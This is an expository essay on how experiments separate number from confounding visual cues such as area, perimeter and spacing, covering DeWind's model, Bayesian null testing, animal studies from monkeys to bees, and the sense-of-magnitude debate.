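Matching is less effective when a subject changes its strategy to suit the display. Suppose the subject picks the set with the smaller dots or, when all the dots are the same size, the set with more total area. The more numerous set has smaller dots when total area or total perimeter is equal, and more total area when dot size is equal. The subject would therefore choose correctly in all three kinds of trial without using number. Matching alone can't exclude this rule, although the rule is contrived and few animals are likely to discover it.

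Another method is to randomise dot size and spacing from trial to trial, with no relation to number, so that no single attribute predicts the answer. Relying on area then doesn't help subjects answer correctly, but area may still influence them. In *The Role of Visual Information in Numerosity Estimation*, Gebuis and Reynvoet (2012) asked people to estimate the number of dots in displays where no single visual property was informative about number, and found that visual properties still influenced the estimates.

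How widely each attribute varies also matters. Park's *Flawed stimulus design in additive-area heuristic studies* gives the example of a task in which number ranges only from 20 to 26 while total area varies fivefold. Park argues that perception adapts to the range of stimuli, so people in such a task are likely to become more sensitive to area. An experimenter could then find a strong influence of area that came partly from the choice of displays.

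Experimenters can also make another attribute, such as total area, agree or conflict with number. In congruent trials the more numerous set has the larger total area, and in incongruent trials it has the smaller. The difference in performance between the two kinds of trial is called the congruency effect. *Dissociation of Size and Distance Effect in Numerical Magnitude Comparison* combined this method with matching. Either total area or convex hull was the same for both arrays, and the property that had to vary as a result was congruent with number in some sets and incongruent in others.

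A subject that still chooses the set with more dots when that set has the smaller total area can't be judging by total area. Failure is less informative, because a subject with even a slight bias towards larger dots will consistently choose the wrong set if the experimenter makes the numbers close enough and the dot sizes different enough. DeWind objects that researchers then mistake a small influence of area for total reliance on it.

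Making one attribute conflict with number also tends to change others. *From automatic integration to selective control* varied convex hull and dot size separately in arrays of 18 to 28 dots. Small dots were 0.2 to 0.3 degrees across, and large ones were 0.4 to 0.5 degrees. With similar numbers of dots, an array of typical large dots must cover about three times the area of an array of typical small ones. The paper describes total area as staying within a narrow range, but the reported spread is more than half the average.

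### Size and spacing

DeWind's own design does not try to eliminate the influence of other attributes. It measures that influence. DeWind, Adams, Platt and Brannon published it in 2015 as *Modeling the approximate number system*. It describes every array by three quantities that can vary independently. One is number, and the others are

size = total area × item area

spacing = field area × field area per item

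where the field is the circle within which the computer places the dots. Enlarging all the dots without adding any changes size alone, and spreading them out changes spacing alone.

Size is defined as total area multiplied by item area so that it can vary independently of number. The logarithm of number is log total area minus log item area, and the logarithm of size is log total area plus log item area. Two quantities can have any sum and any difference, so number and size can take any combination of values. The 8 dots from the earlier example have a size of 800 × 100 = 80,000. For 16 dots to have the same size, each must have an area of about 71. Their total area is 41% larger than that of the 8 dots, and their item area is 29% smaller.

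DeWind's participants saw two arrays of 8 to 32 dots for a quarter of a second and chose the one with more. Size and spacing each varied over a fourfold range, as number did. Fifteen people completed at least 750 trials, and another five completed up to 7,500. DeWind then fitted an equation to each person's choices:

Probability of choosing right = Φ(β_side + β_num log₂ *r*_num + β_size log₂ *r*_size + β_spacing log₂ *r*_spacing)

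Each *r* is the right-hand array's value divided by the left-hand array's, so log₂ *r* is 1 when the right-hand value is double the left and −1 when it is half. The β terms are weights estimated from the person's choices, and β_side allows for a habit of favouring one side. Φ, the cumulative normal curve, turns the sum into a probability, so a sum of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84% and 2 gives 98%. The full model also allows for occasional guesses.

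DeWind illustrates the model with an imaginary person whose weights are 2.36 for number, 0.5 for size and 0.5 for spacing, with no preference for either side. Suppose this person sees 8 dots on the left and 16 on the right, in fields of the same area. Log₂ *r*_num is then 1. Each dot on the right has half as much field, so spacing halves and log₂ *r*_spacing is −1. The size ratio depends on what else the experimenter matched.

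| What the 16 dots share with the 8 | log₂ *r*_size | Sum | Chooses the 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item area | 1 | 2.36 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 2.36 | 99% |
| Total area | −1 | 2.36 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.36 | 91% |
| Total perimeter | −3 | 2.36 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 0.36 | 64% |

The numbers of dots and the person's sensitivity to number are the same in every row. DeWind interprets size and spacing as shifting how many dots there seem to be. In the last row, the shift is so large that the comparison is as hard as comparing 8 dots with about 9 of equal size and spacing. If the numbers were closer, the same person could be systematically wrong. For example, the person would choose 20 dots of area 32 over 16 dots of area 100 only about 23% of the time if spacing were equal.

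Earlier models treat every error as imprecision in the sense of number, so under them this person would appear to have a sharp number sense in one experiment and a poor one in another. DeWind compared the models on the five people with the most trials. The earlier models estimated much higher imprecision for incongruent trials than for congruent ones, while the new model's estimates were similar for both.

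Researchers can also apply the equation to displays made for other purposes, as long as the three quantities don't always vary together. *Significant Inter-Test Reliability across Approximate Number System Assessments* does this for 57 people who had taken two tests that controlled the dots differently. Braham and colleagues used a similar regression on 132 adults, with total area and convex hull in place of size and spacing. The ratio between the numbers still strongly predicted whether a person answered correctly.

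DeWind suggests extending the design to sequences by replacing total area with the summed duration of the events, and field area with the duration of the whole sequence. The current equation leaves out other influences, such as how long people see the dots and whether the dots form clumps.

### How to read the weights

The weights have to be interpreted together because other attributes are combinations of number, size and spacing. For example, total area is the square root of the product of number and size. A person who judged only by total area would therefore have equal weights for number and size, so a substantial weight for number does not by itself show that a person is judging number.

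| What guides the choices | Number | Size | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total area | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total perimeter | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Field area | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Density | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Only the proportions matter for identifying the attribute. Larger weights in the same proportions mean finer discrimination.

A weight for number gives the effect of changing number while the other quantities in the equation stay fixed, so it depends on what those quantities are. Park shows that reading a weight by itself can therefore mislead, using data from an experiment by Tomlinson and colleagues in which adults judged which of two arrays had more total area. The weight for number was 1.06 when the equation also included size, −0.34 when it included total area instead, and −3.13 when it included total perimeter, although all three equations describe nearly identical behaviour.

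To find which attribute best describes a person's choices, DeWind treats the three weights as an arrow in a space whose axes are number, size and spacing. Each attribute's row in the table gives its direction in this space, and the attribute whose direction is closest to the arrow describes the choices best. In Park's analysis, the arrow for people judging total area was about 8 degrees from the total-area direction, and the arrow for another group judging number was about 1 degree from the number direction.

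By this measure, the judgments of 17 of DeWind's 20 adults were closest to number, two adults' were closest to total perimeter, and one adult's could not be classified. This is good evidence that most of them met the dominance standard, since the comparison covered ten other attributes and used every trial. Nineteen of the 20 also saw more widely spaced dots as more numerous. *The role of spatial information in an approximate cross-modal number matching task* says studies have consistently found that people use spatial cues such as field area and convex hull.

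The directions for number and total perimeter, however, are only about 18 degrees apart, and a person is classified as using total perimeter once the weight for size exceeds about 16% of the weight for number. DeWind's imaginary person, meant to illustrate someone who judges number with some bias, has a weight for size that is 21% of the weight for number, so that person's arrow lies slightly closer to total perimeter. Real people are classified only when the difference is statistically significant, but two people with similar habits could still be put in different categories. DeWind accepts that bias and reliance on another attribute lie on a continuum.

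### Why finding no effect is not enough

DeWind classed people as unbiased if number had a significant effect on their choices and neither size nor spacing came close to having one (*p* > 0.1). None of the 20 adults met this criterion, and meeting it would not have shown that their judgements were invariant to size and spacing.

Suppose an animal sees 100 pairs of displays in which both displays have the same number of dots but one has more total area, and it chooses the one with more area 54 times. An animal with no bias would produce a result at least this lopsided about half the time (*p* ≈ 0.48), so the preference is not significant. If the animal made the same choice 540 times out of 1,000, the preference would be significant (*p* ≈ 0.01). The preference is 54% in both cases, but the first experiment had too few trials to detect it.

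When DeWind reanalysed the adults' data using fewer trials per person, bias was detectable in fewer people. *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines* used the same kind of analysis with 300 trials per person and classed 5 of its 40 adults as unbiased. Those five may have been less biased than DeWind's participants, or 300 trials may have been too few to detect their bias. If experimenters treat a non-significant bias as no bias, running fewer trials per subject can increase the number of subjects they class as unbiased. The same problem arises when they test whether a unit in an artificial network ignores area.

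Group averages can also hide individual biases. In the group of 40, the average weight for size did not differ significantly from zero (*p* = 0.18), yet only those five people seemed free of influence from both size and spacing. If some people see larger dots as more numerous and others as less numerous, the average can be near zero even when most individuals are biased. One of DeWind's five most-tested participants had a negative weight for size, although most people's weights were positive.

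If the preverbal counter adds the same cup for every item, the size of a dot should make no difference to the count. This prediction of no difference is a null hypothesis. In *The Importance of Proving the Null*, Gallistel (2009) argues that many important scientific claims take this form and that conventional significance tests can't support them, because they can only reject a null hypothesis or fail to reject it. The paper's examples come from conditioning, attention and reaching, but its method applies equally well to dots.

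Gallistel's remedy is to compare the null hypothesis with a definite alternative. The Bayes factor makes this comparison by dividing the probability of the data if there is no effect by their average probability if the effect lies somewhere in a stated range. For the animal that chose the larger area 54 times out of 100, the probability of that result is 0.058 if it has no bias. If its true preference could be anything from 50% to 100%, the average probability is 0.016, so the odds are about 3.7 to 1 in favour of no bias. But if the alternative covers only small biases, from 50% to 60%, the average probability is 0.067, and the odds are about 1.2 to 1 in favour of a bias.

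Vague alternative hypotheses do badly because they spread their predictions over many results that did not occur. Gallistel therefore recommends repeating the calculation with smaller and smaller limits on the possible effect. If the odds favour the null hypothesis at every limit, no alternative of this kind is better supported. In one of the paper's examples, an experiment by Gottlieb, giving animals eight times as many training trials in the same total time seemed not to speed up their learning. The odds were 32 to 1 in favour of no effect when the alternative allowed any effect up to the full eightfold difference, and they still favoured no effect however small Gallistel made the limit.

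Even then, the odds approach 1 to 1 as the limit approaches zero, because a tiny effect and no effect predict almost the same data. If an animal chose the larger area 500 times out of 1,000, the odds would be about 5 to 1 against a bias somewhere between 50% and 60%, but only 1.3 to 1 against one between 50% and 52%. How strongly an experiment supports the claim that area has no effect on judgements of number therefore depends on how small a bias it could have ruled out.

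## Whether animals judge by set size

In 1988 the psychologists Hank Davis and Rachelle Pérusse argued that animals attend to number only as a last resort, when no difference in shape, colour, brightness, size or duration would let them solve the task. Solé Pi and colleagues give the usual reason for this view, that judging how many items there are takes more mental effort than judging how much there is. Gallistel and Gelman hold instead that animals routinely register number.

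The last-resort hypothesis is about which cue animals prefer, so it could hold even for an animal that is quite good at number. It predicts that an animal free to use either area or number will use area, and will follow area when the two conflict. It also predicts that animals will use number mainly in laboratories, after training that has made every other cue unreliable. The mosquitofish results fit these predictions well, since fish that could use total area relied on it, and those that couldn't still learned the task.

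Many demonstrations of numerical ability in animals therefore don't test the hypothesis. In the 1940s Otto Koehler trained pigeons to peck at a cluster of exactly three seeds and ignore a cluster of two, as *Number-Based Visual Generalisation in the Honeybee* recounts. Such training can show what a pigeon can learn, but a pigeon in the wild might never use the ability.

### Monkeys

Brannon and Terrace (1998), in *Ordering of the Numerosities 1 to 9 by Monkeys*, tested two rhesus monkeys. On each trial, a touchscreen showed four pictures containing 1, 2, 3 and 4 items. The pictures' positions changed from trial to trial. The monkey had to touch the pictures in ascending order of number, and a single error ended the trial. A monkey that touched them in random order would succeed on about 4% of trials (1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2).

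The pictures were of seven types. In one, all the items were the same size, in another, the four pictures had the same total area, and in the most varied, size, shape and colour all changed at random. The monkeys trained on 35 sets of pictures, with at least 60 trials on each, so they could have memorised the order of the pictures in each set. Brannon and Terrace then showed them 150 new sets, once each. The monkeys completed 60% of the sequences correctly when the items were of equal size, 57% when total area was equal, and 24%, about six times chance, when size, shape and colour varied.

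Brannon and Terrace argue that the monkeys can't have been using number as a last resort, because they learned about it in training when memorising each set would have been enough. But the training did favour number, because it carried over from each of the 35 sets to the next and memorised pictures did not.

The next test used pairs of pictures with 1 to 9 items. The monkeys earned food only for pairs drawn from the familiar numbers 1 to 4, so they could not learn the order of 5 to 9 from rewards. The pictures were new on every trial, and the smaller number had the larger total area half the time. On pairs drawn from 5 to 9, the monkeys chose in ascending order on 73% and 75% of trials. They were above chance on all ten pairs except 6 against 8, 7 against 8 and 8 against 9. Whether the smaller number had the larger area made no significant difference.

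These monkeys performed above chance when they couldn't rely on area, and they applied what they had learned to new items and new numbers the first time they saw them. This nearly meets Gallistel's standard, though only within vision. None of the seven types of picture had equal total perimeter, so the experiment doesn't rule out that the monkeys used perimeter. Their performance also wasn't invariant, since accuracy depended heavily on how varied the items were, perhaps because varied pictures are harder to take in.

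Scientific American's *Monkey Hear, Monkey Count* describes another experiment by Brannon's group, which gives evidence that monkeys can match number across senses. Rhesus monkeys heard either two or three unfamiliar monkeys calling and could then look at a video of two animals or one of three. Most looked at the video that matched the number of voices. They did this without training, which makes the result stronger evidence than a trained transfer would be. But the experiment covered only two and three, and a system for tracking individual objects might be enough to match numbers that small.

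In 2007, Cantlon and Brannon tested whether monkeys match pictures by number or by other attributes. A monkey saw a sample picture and then chose between two more, one that matched the sample in number and one that matched it in colour, shape or total area. Either choice counted as correct. All the monkeys chose by number when the ratio between the numbers was large enough, which is evidence against the idea that they use number only when nothing else is available.

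Ferrigno, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Universal and uniquely human factors in spontaneous number perception*, also let subjects choose which cue to use. Two monkeys learned to sort displays of dots into "little" and "a lot" by choosing one of two symbols. All the training dots were the same size, so total area and number rose together and the monkeys could sort by either. The experimenters then mixed in probe displays in which area and number varied separately, and rewarded every response to a probe so that rewards couldn't teach the monkeys which cue to prefer.

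The monkeys' choices depended more on number (weight 0.126) than on area (0.027), but the difference only just reached significance (*p* = 0.05). The paper's table gives a standard error of 0.143 for the area weight, which doesn't fit that test result, though 0.043 would. Number outweighed area much more clearly in American adults, in American 4- and 5-year-olds, and in adults of the Tsimane', a Bolivian people, many of whom have had little schooling.

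This supports dominance for monkeys, but only weakly and only over area. Ferrigno and colleagues also checked density, convex hull, perimeter and dot size, and number dominated each time. However, they pooled all the groups for those checks, and the two monkeys supplied fewer than a tenth of the responses. The monkeys' results do count against the prediction that an animal free to use area will use it and ignore number.

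### Chicks, newly hatched fish and snails

Laboratory monkeys have often done thousands of trials before the critical test. Rugani, Vallortigara and Regolin (2013), in *Numerical Abstraction in Young Domestic Chicks (Gallus gallus)*, avoided this by using chicks that were a few hours old when they arrived. Each chick lived for about two days in a cage with four small screens, two with pictures of 5 items and two with pictures of 10. Food was behind the 5s for half the chicks and behind the 10s for the other half. The items on each screen differed in colour, shape and size, and the experimenters changed the pictures three times a day. On the third day, they put each chick in the middle of a runway with 5 new items at one end and 10 at the other, and timed how long it spent near each set.

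The chicks spent about 65% of this time near the number that had been paired with food. Those fed behind the 5s did as well as those fed behind the 10s, so they weren't just drawn to fuller pictures. Other chicks scored 63% with 10 against 20, but 49% with 6 against 9, so success depended on the ratio.

Controlling area and perimeter made almost no difference to the chicks' scores. On 5 against 10, they scored 64% when the items had random sizes, 67% when total perimeter was equal and 65% when total area was equal. During rearing, the item sizes for both numbers came from the same range, so ten items would usually have covered more area than five. If the chicks had learned about area, their scores should have dropped when it was equal in the test, as the mosquitofish's did.

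The chicks performed above chance without help from area or perimeter, but they may have been judging density, because the screens were all the same size and 10 items on a screen had twice the density of 5. They also transferred what they had learned to items of new colours and shapes. In a 2011 experiment that Rugani and colleagues discuss, however, chicks that watched identical red squares disappear one at a time behind two screens found the larger group only when other quantities differed along with number.

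Zebrafish hatch two to three days after fertilisation, while their nervous systems are still forming. In *Quantity discrimination in newly hatched zebrafish suggests hardwired numerical abilities* (2023), Lucon-Xiccato, Gatto and colleagues raised larvae in tanks with black vertical bars on the walls, which led the larvae to like bars. At a week old, each larva could swim towards either of two groups of bars. The larvae preferred the larger group when the choice was 1 bar against 4, 1 against 3 and, more weakly, 1 against 2.

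The researchers then tested 2 bars against 4, with 30 larvae in each of four conditions. The larvae spent 66% of their choosing time near the 4 bars when density was equal, 69% when total area and overall brightness were equal, 58% when convex hull was equal, and 60% when both area and convex hull were equal. All four results were above chance, and the researchers conclude that number was the only reliable cue left.

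The researchers didn't match total perimeter, so at least one other cue remained. In the first experiment they equalised area by making the bars of the larger group narrower, and four narrow bars have more edge than two wide ones of the same height. A larva drawn to vertical edges would therefore choose the larger group. Larvae in that experiment also preferred the larger group more strongly when area was equal (70%) than when it wasn't (56%), although equalising area should have made no difference if number alone guided them. They may have preferred narrow bars. The larvae meet the above-chance standard for several attributes taken separately, but the experiment can't establish dominance or invariance.

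Width was an even bigger problem in an experiment on snails. The dune snail *Theba pisana* lives on Mediterranean beaches where the sand can reach 75 °C in summer, well above the temperature that kills it, so at dawn it has to find a plant stem and climb. In *Continuous versus discrete quantity discrimination in dune snail*, Bisazza and Gatto (2021) put snails in the middle of a bright arena with black bars on the white wall in place of stems. The snails were surprisingly good at choosing the larger group of bars. All 24 chose 4 bars over 1, and 17 of 24 chose 5 over 4, but they were at chance with 5 against 6.

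Snails' preference for 4 bars over 3 disappeared when Bisazza and Gatto equalised total area by making the 3 bars wider. A further test showed that snails prefer wide bars, which may look closer or offer better cover, so the result did not establish that they had been choosing by area, as it usually would. When Bisazza and Gatto equalised area by height instead, the preference for 4 returned.

| Choice | What was equal | Snails' choices | Larger summed width |
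|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bars or 3 | Convex hull | 21 of 30 chose 4 | The 4 bars |
| 4 narrow bars or 3 wide | Total area | 13 of 30 chose 4 | Neither |
| The same, with all bars twice as wide | Total area | 12 of 30 chose 4 | Neither |
| Wide bars or narrow | Number and total area | 21 of 30 chose wide | The wide bars |
| 4 short bars or 3 tall | Total area and convex hull | 22 of 30 chose 4 | The 4 bars |

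Total area can't explain the last two rows. Perimeter also explains the results poorly, because the wide bars in the fourth row had less perimeter than the narrow ones, and the 4 short bars had almost the same perimeter as the 3 tall ones. Bisazza and Gatto leave open whether the snails use number. They point out that a preference for larger areas and wide bars, together with a way of detecting upright bars, could explain all the results.

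A simpler explanation is that the snails compared the summed width of the bars (last column). They preferred whichever group had the greater summed width and had no preference when it was equal. They also chose upright bars over horizontal ones of the same size (23 of 30), so they would have to add up the widths of upright objects in particular, which is plausible for an animal looking for stems. On this evidence, the snails were not choosing by area, convex hull or, probably, perimeter, but a non-numerical rule still fits their choices.

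### Choices between portions of food

Experiments with food make it harder to infer what an animal can perceive, because a hungry animal has good reason to care about the amount of food and little reason to care about the number of pieces. Solé Pi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which dogs took the larger total amount even when it came in fewer pieces, and had no preference when the totals were equal. Chimpanzees sometimes chose the set with the largest single piece even though that set contained less food overall.

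Solé Pi and colleagues tested 26 cats, 28 dogs and 38 people with equal areas in different arrangements. The animals chose between flat portions of food shaped as one circle, a ring, four small circles or eight small circles. Cats had no significant preference between any two arrangements, although they should have preferred the eight pieces to the one if they went by number. Dogs preferred the single circle to the eight pieces, possibly because one large piece is easier to defend from other dogs.

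The cats' result is weaker evidence against their using number than it seems. Each of the 26 cats chose once between each pair of arrangements, so at least 19 (73%) had to choose the same way for the result to be significant. When one portion had twice the area of the other, the same cats took the larger one only 66% of the time, and the researchers could detect this preference only because they had 104 choices. They would probably have missed an equally strong preference for number.

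The dogs didn't reliably choose the larger portion even when it had twice the area, so we can't learn much from their results about how they compare quantities. The people had to click on the image with the larger black area, so they weren't free to choose whether to judge by area or number. Their preference for one circle over four dots may reflect how people perceive area, but it isn't evidence that they neglect number. Convex hull also differed between the arrangements.

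So the experiment doesn't establish any of the four kinds of independence in cats or dogs. The best evidence about cats is still the earlier experiment with 2 and 3 dots, which doesn't rule out that the cats relied on area alone. Not all animals choose food by total amount. Rugani and colleagues cite experiments in which rhesus monkeys chose three pieces of apple over one piece of the same total volume, and horses also chose the larger number when volume was equal.

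An animal may also use number in one setting and not in another. Bisazza and Gatto note that fish choosing between two shoals can tell them apart when the smaller has 85% as many fish as the larger. The choosing fish compare the total area of the fish or the amount of movement, although they seem able to use number in other situations. A fish looking for safety in a shoal may do just as well judging by movement as by number.

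### Honeybees

Bisazza and Gatto described the honeybee as the only invertebrate for which there was convincing evidence of a true number system in their report of snail experiments, published on 12 February 2021. Twelve days later, MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021) reported in *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks* that honeybees could pass a standard number test without using number.

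The researchers borrowed their displays from an earlier experiment that had seemed to show number sense in bees. Each display had between one and four black shapes on a white card, and the shapes' total area was the same on every card. Half of the 20 bees found sugar solution at the card with more shapes and bitter quinine at the card with fewer, and the other half learned the reverse. The bees took about 41 choices on average to get at least 8 out of 10 right. When tested with a shape they hadn't trained on, they chose correctly 71% of the time.

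The bees had passed a transfer test with equal total area, but equal area doesn't mean equal edge length. Across the whole set of cards, number correlated with edge length (0.93), spatial frequency, which measures how much a picture alternates between dark and light (0.92), and, more weakly, convex hull (0.44).

Two further tests separated these cues from number. In one, every card had two shapes, but some cards had more edge, a larger hull and a higher spatial frequency. A bee judging by number should have had no preference. Bees trained to choose "more" favoured the cards with more of these cues, and those trained to choose "fewer" favoured the cards with less. About 67% of choices followed the cues. In the other test, cards with two shapes had more edge, hull and spatial frequency than cards with three. The bees again followed these cues rather than number, on about 63% of choices.

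Number had little effect on these bees' choices and clearly wasn't the dominant cue. The result also shows a weakness in transfer tests within a single sense. A bee that has learned to look for more edge will choose correctly with squares, circles or diamonds, so its success with new shapes isn't evidence that it has abstracted number.

MaBouDi and colleagues also built an artificial network of nine neurons that could do the task without using number. Seven sensory neurons responded to different levels of spatial frequency, an eighth combined their signals into a decision, and a ninth adjusted the connections after reward or punishment. The network learned the "more" and "fewer" rules and applied them to new shapes and to larger numbers than it had trained on. It also ranked an empty card below a card with one shape, because an empty card has no spatial frequency. Researchers had taken the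 same result in bees as evidence that they grasp zero. The model shows that these tests can't exclude the possibility that bees use spatial frequency, though it doesn't establish that they do.

Lorenzi, Perrino and Vallortigara (2021), in *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains*, accept that the experiment makes it hard to tell what an animal has learned, but argue that bees may have a sense of number as well as of other quantities. Their argument is fair, because the bees could succeed in training by using edge or spatial frequency and never needed to use number. Like the mosquitofish, they might still learn to use number under stricter training.

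*Quantitative abilities of invertebrates* describes a related dispute, in which Shaki and Fischer questioned the training and transfer tests in a series of bee experiments by Howard and colleagues. Howard and colleagues replied that they had used thousands of different patterns and had controlled convex hull, density, spatial arrangement and total area. That list omits edge length and spatial frequency, the quantities most closely tied to number in the displays that MaBouDi and colleagues tested.

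MaBouDi and colleagues found no recent study that controlled for spatial frequency. *Archerfish number discrimination* later analysed it in the displays shown to the fish. Spatial frequency didn't always rise with number, and its overall strength didn't seem to influence the fish's choices. This makes the archerfish a stronger case than the honeybee on this point, though the analysis left out the part of spatial frequency that depends on where the edges fall.

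*An insect brain organizes numbers on a left-to-right mental number line* uses a different design. Bees trained on one number then saw two identical displays of another number, one on the left and one on the right. They tended to choose the left or right display depending on how the new number compared with the trained one. The researchers argue that this avoids the usual objection, because two identical displays can't differ in edge or area. But the bee may still have compared both displays with the one it remembered, and if the new displays had more edge, it could have gone right for that reason. The design rules this out only if the remembered and new displays are also matched in edge and area.

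In *Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items in Visual Patterns*, researchers filmed the flight paths of bumblebees learning to tell two items from four, or one from three. The bees inspected the items one after another, even when there were very few, and less than 1% of the time went back to one they had already inspected. They also transferred what they had learned to new numbers, shapes and colours.

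Gallistel's accumulator needs this behaviour to count items that are all present at once, a problem that Brannon and Terrace had also raised. Bumblebees seem to solve it by flying from item to item. However, they also spent longer on patterns with more items, so they might have judged by inspection time, much as mice combine their count of lever presses with elapsed time. An experimenter could test this by spacing the items so that a bee takes as long to inspect two as four.

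### Neurons that respond to number

A single neuron might respond to only one cue even when an animal's choices depend on number and other cues together. In 2002 Nieder, Freedman and Miller trained monkeys to judge whether two successive displays had the same number of items, from one to five, while recording from neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Many neurons were number-selective, firing most strongly for one number and less for numbers further from it. The neurons kept much the same preferences when the researchers varied the size and arrangement of the items, and when they used displays with equal total area, equal total perimeter or different density.

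Those monkeys had earned rewards for attending to number, so training might have produced the neurons' selectivity. In 2013, Viswanathan and Nieder therefore recorded from monkeys that had learned to judge the colour of dots and had never needed to notice their number. They still found number-selective neurons, in both the parietal and the prefrontal cortex. Nieder's laboratory later found such neurons in crows without number training, and Kobylkov and colleagues found them in young chicks. At least some brains seem to register number even when nothing depends on it, which the last-resort hypothesis would not predict. These findings do not show whether the animals use that information.

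The controls in these experiments have the same limits as those in behavioural ones. Viswanathan and Nieder used some displays in which total area and density stayed constant as number rose, so the items still spread over more space. Researchers also usually class a neuron as number-selective if number has a significant effect on its firing and the type of display doesn't. A neuron can meet the second condition because there were too few trials to reveal an effect of display type. There is good evidence that some neurons respond more to number than to the controlled attributes, but it doesn't establish that their responses are strictly invariant to other attributes.

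The firing patterns also help test Gallistel's account of mental magnitudes. The main alternative to scalar variability is that the brain represents the logarithm of number, with the same amount of noise throughout. Both predict almost the same behaviour, because equal ratios are equal distances on a logarithmic scale. Lorenzi and colleagues conclude that the neurons fit the logarithmic scale better. A neuron that fires most for one number also differs from an accumulator, whose level rises with each item, although a brain could use an accumulator at an earlier stage and number-selective neurons later.

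Most of the direct brain recordings available to Lorenzi and colleagues in 2021 came from primates and one species of bird, so there was no comparable evidence for most of the animals that seem to choose by number. They do describe neurons in frogs and toads that seem to count the pulses in a mating call. The first pulse inhibits the neuron, later pulses gradually excite it, and it fires once enough have arrived. But the neuron tracks the number of pulses only when they come at particular intervals, so Lorenzi and colleagues doubt that it is really counting.

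## The objection that number is never perceived separately

Each of the animal experiments left some attribute uncontrolled, such as total perimeter for Brannon and Terrace's monkeys and summed width for the snails. A better experiment could control either one, but two groups of psychologists argue that better experiments won't solve the underlying problem.

The milder version of the objection is the sense-of-magnitude theory, proposed by Leibovich, Katzin and colleagues (2017) in *From "sense of number" to "sense of magnitude"*. They think people are born able to tell apart continuous magnitudes such as area and density, but perhaps not numbers. In their account, infants can develop an idea of number only after learning that more toys usually take up more of the toy box, and adults use number and the other attributes together when they compare two groups.

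Gebuis, Cohen Kadosh and Gevers (2016) go further in *Sensory-integration system rather than approximate number system underlies numerosity processing*. They propose that the brain never extracts number from a display, but instead gives each attribute a weight, which is larger when the two displays differ more in that attribute. The balance of the weights determines which display seems to have more items.

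The two groups share most of an argument:

1. Number always varies together with some non-numerical attribute.
2. No pair of displays can differ in number alone, so controlling one attribute leaves another uncontrolled.
3. Other attributes influence judgements of number even when they are irrelevant to the task and give no reliable clue to the answer.
4. Other attributes can therefore explain successful judgements of number, without any representation of number.

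Clarke and Beck reject two arguments for the conclusion. They call the one from the first two premises the argument from confounds and the one from the third premise the argument from congruency.

### When a confound explains a result

For sets of identical dots, the second premise follows from the geometry of area and perimeter. Leibovich and colleagues extend it to hearing, where more sounds in the same time mean a faster tempo. The first premise holds less strictly outside the laboratory. They give the example that a shopping cart filled with a few large items takes less time at the checkout than a half-empty cart with many small ones.

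An attribute that varies with number in a test explains a subject's success only if the subject had some reason to rely on it. Leibovich and colleagues object that tempo varied with number when Meck and Church tested their rats, but tempo had never been a cue to the correct lever for those rats.

The objection is stronger when experimenters match total area in some trials and dot size in others, because a subject could switch between choosing smaller dots and choosing more total area. Clarke and Beck accept that this could happen, but they don't think it is a reasonable ground for doubt, because a critic who can pick a different attribute for each condition can explain almost any result afterwards. They ask critics for a single function of the attributes, or a principled rule for switching between them, that predicts the whole pattern of choices across conditions.

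In at least one experiment, subjects do seem to have switched strategies, as the critics suggest. Judge, Evans and Vyas repeated Brannon and Terrace's experiment in 2005, and their monkeys also seemed able to judge numbers from 1 to 9. Gebuis and colleagues point out that this was true only of the pooled data. When Judge's team analysed each kind of area control separately, the results suggested that the monkeys had probably used area, among other strategies.

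DeWind's data count against the switching rule for human adults. A person who favoured smaller dots would have a negative weight for size in DeWind's equation, but most of the adults had a positive one. Leibovich and colleagues make a different objection, that people could do well on DeWind's displays by choosing the larger area if, for example, area and number had a correlation of 0.7.

Their guess is about right. When number and size vary independently over equal ranges, the correlation between number and total area is 1/√2, or 0.71, on logarithmic scales. Choosing by area would therefore have given many correct answers, but it would also have produced equal weights for number and size. Most of the adults' weights fitted choosing by number better.

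Gebuis and colleagues offer a general mechanism but don't fix its weights in advance. More salient attributes get more weight, so the theory can accommodate a bias towards large dots in one experiment and small dots in another without predicting either. Fixed weights would make it easier to test. Since total area divided by average item area gives the number of items, a system that gave these two attributes equal and opposite weights on logarithmic scales would follow number in every display. A system with other weights would make systematic errors, and experimenters could check whether people make the same ones.

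If the weights did follow number, Clarke and Beck would say that the system represents number. They compare this to seeing depth. The visual system computes depth from several cues, including the difference between the two eyes' images and the way things shift as the head moves, yet people see depth and not just the cues. Only depth explains why such different cues lead to the same judgement. So the brain could derive number from area and density and still represent number.

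Clarke and Beck also cite the dumbbell effect, which two laboratories reported in 2009. People said which of two arrays had more items while ignoring thin lines scattered among them. When the lines joined items in pairs, like dumbbells, people judged the array to have fewer items. A small break in each line made the effect much weaker.

The break hardly alters total area, density or convex hull, but it changes the number of separate objects. A system that only added up surface or edge should barely respond to it. This makes the dumbbell effect some of the best evidence that people register the number of objects, and Clarke and Beck found no discussion of it by the critics. The effect doesn't establish that area and density have no influence.

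### What a bias proves

Plenty of evidence supports the third premise. Leibovich and Henik had adults compare arrays of 5 to 25 dots in which five other attributes correlated as little as possible with number. Those attributes still accounted for about half of the explained variance in accuracy and speed. Smets and colleagues found that people compared numbers best when every attribute agreed with number, less well when the experimenters manipulated one attribute at a time, and worst when they manipulated four at once. A person's score for number sense precision therefore depends partly on the displays used in the test.

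Gebuis and colleagues use such results to question what purpose a separate number system would serve. They give the example of someone choosing between two queues at passport control. They argue that it would be strange for the brain to work out which queue has fewer people and then let the people's height distort the answer.

Clarke and Beck reply that the same reasoning would imply that people can't perceive duration, because the size and brightness of an object affect how long people think it stayed in view. Nobody draws that conclusion, since a bias between two representations is no evidence that one of them is missing.

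They add that number also affects judgements of area and density. The evidence for this is mixed. In an experiment by Leibovich's group with sets of 2 to 4 dots, area always affected judgements of number, but number affected judgements of area only in people who had done the number task first. In other experiments, number interfered more than area did. The reply about duration doesn't depend on whether the influence runs both ways.

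A bias could enter before the brain estimates number, if large or crowded dots are harder to separate. It could also enter afterwards, when an estimate of number and an impression of area compete to determine one response. Or it could come from using area as well as number, which might improve the judgement because the number sense is imprecise and larger numbers usually come with more area.

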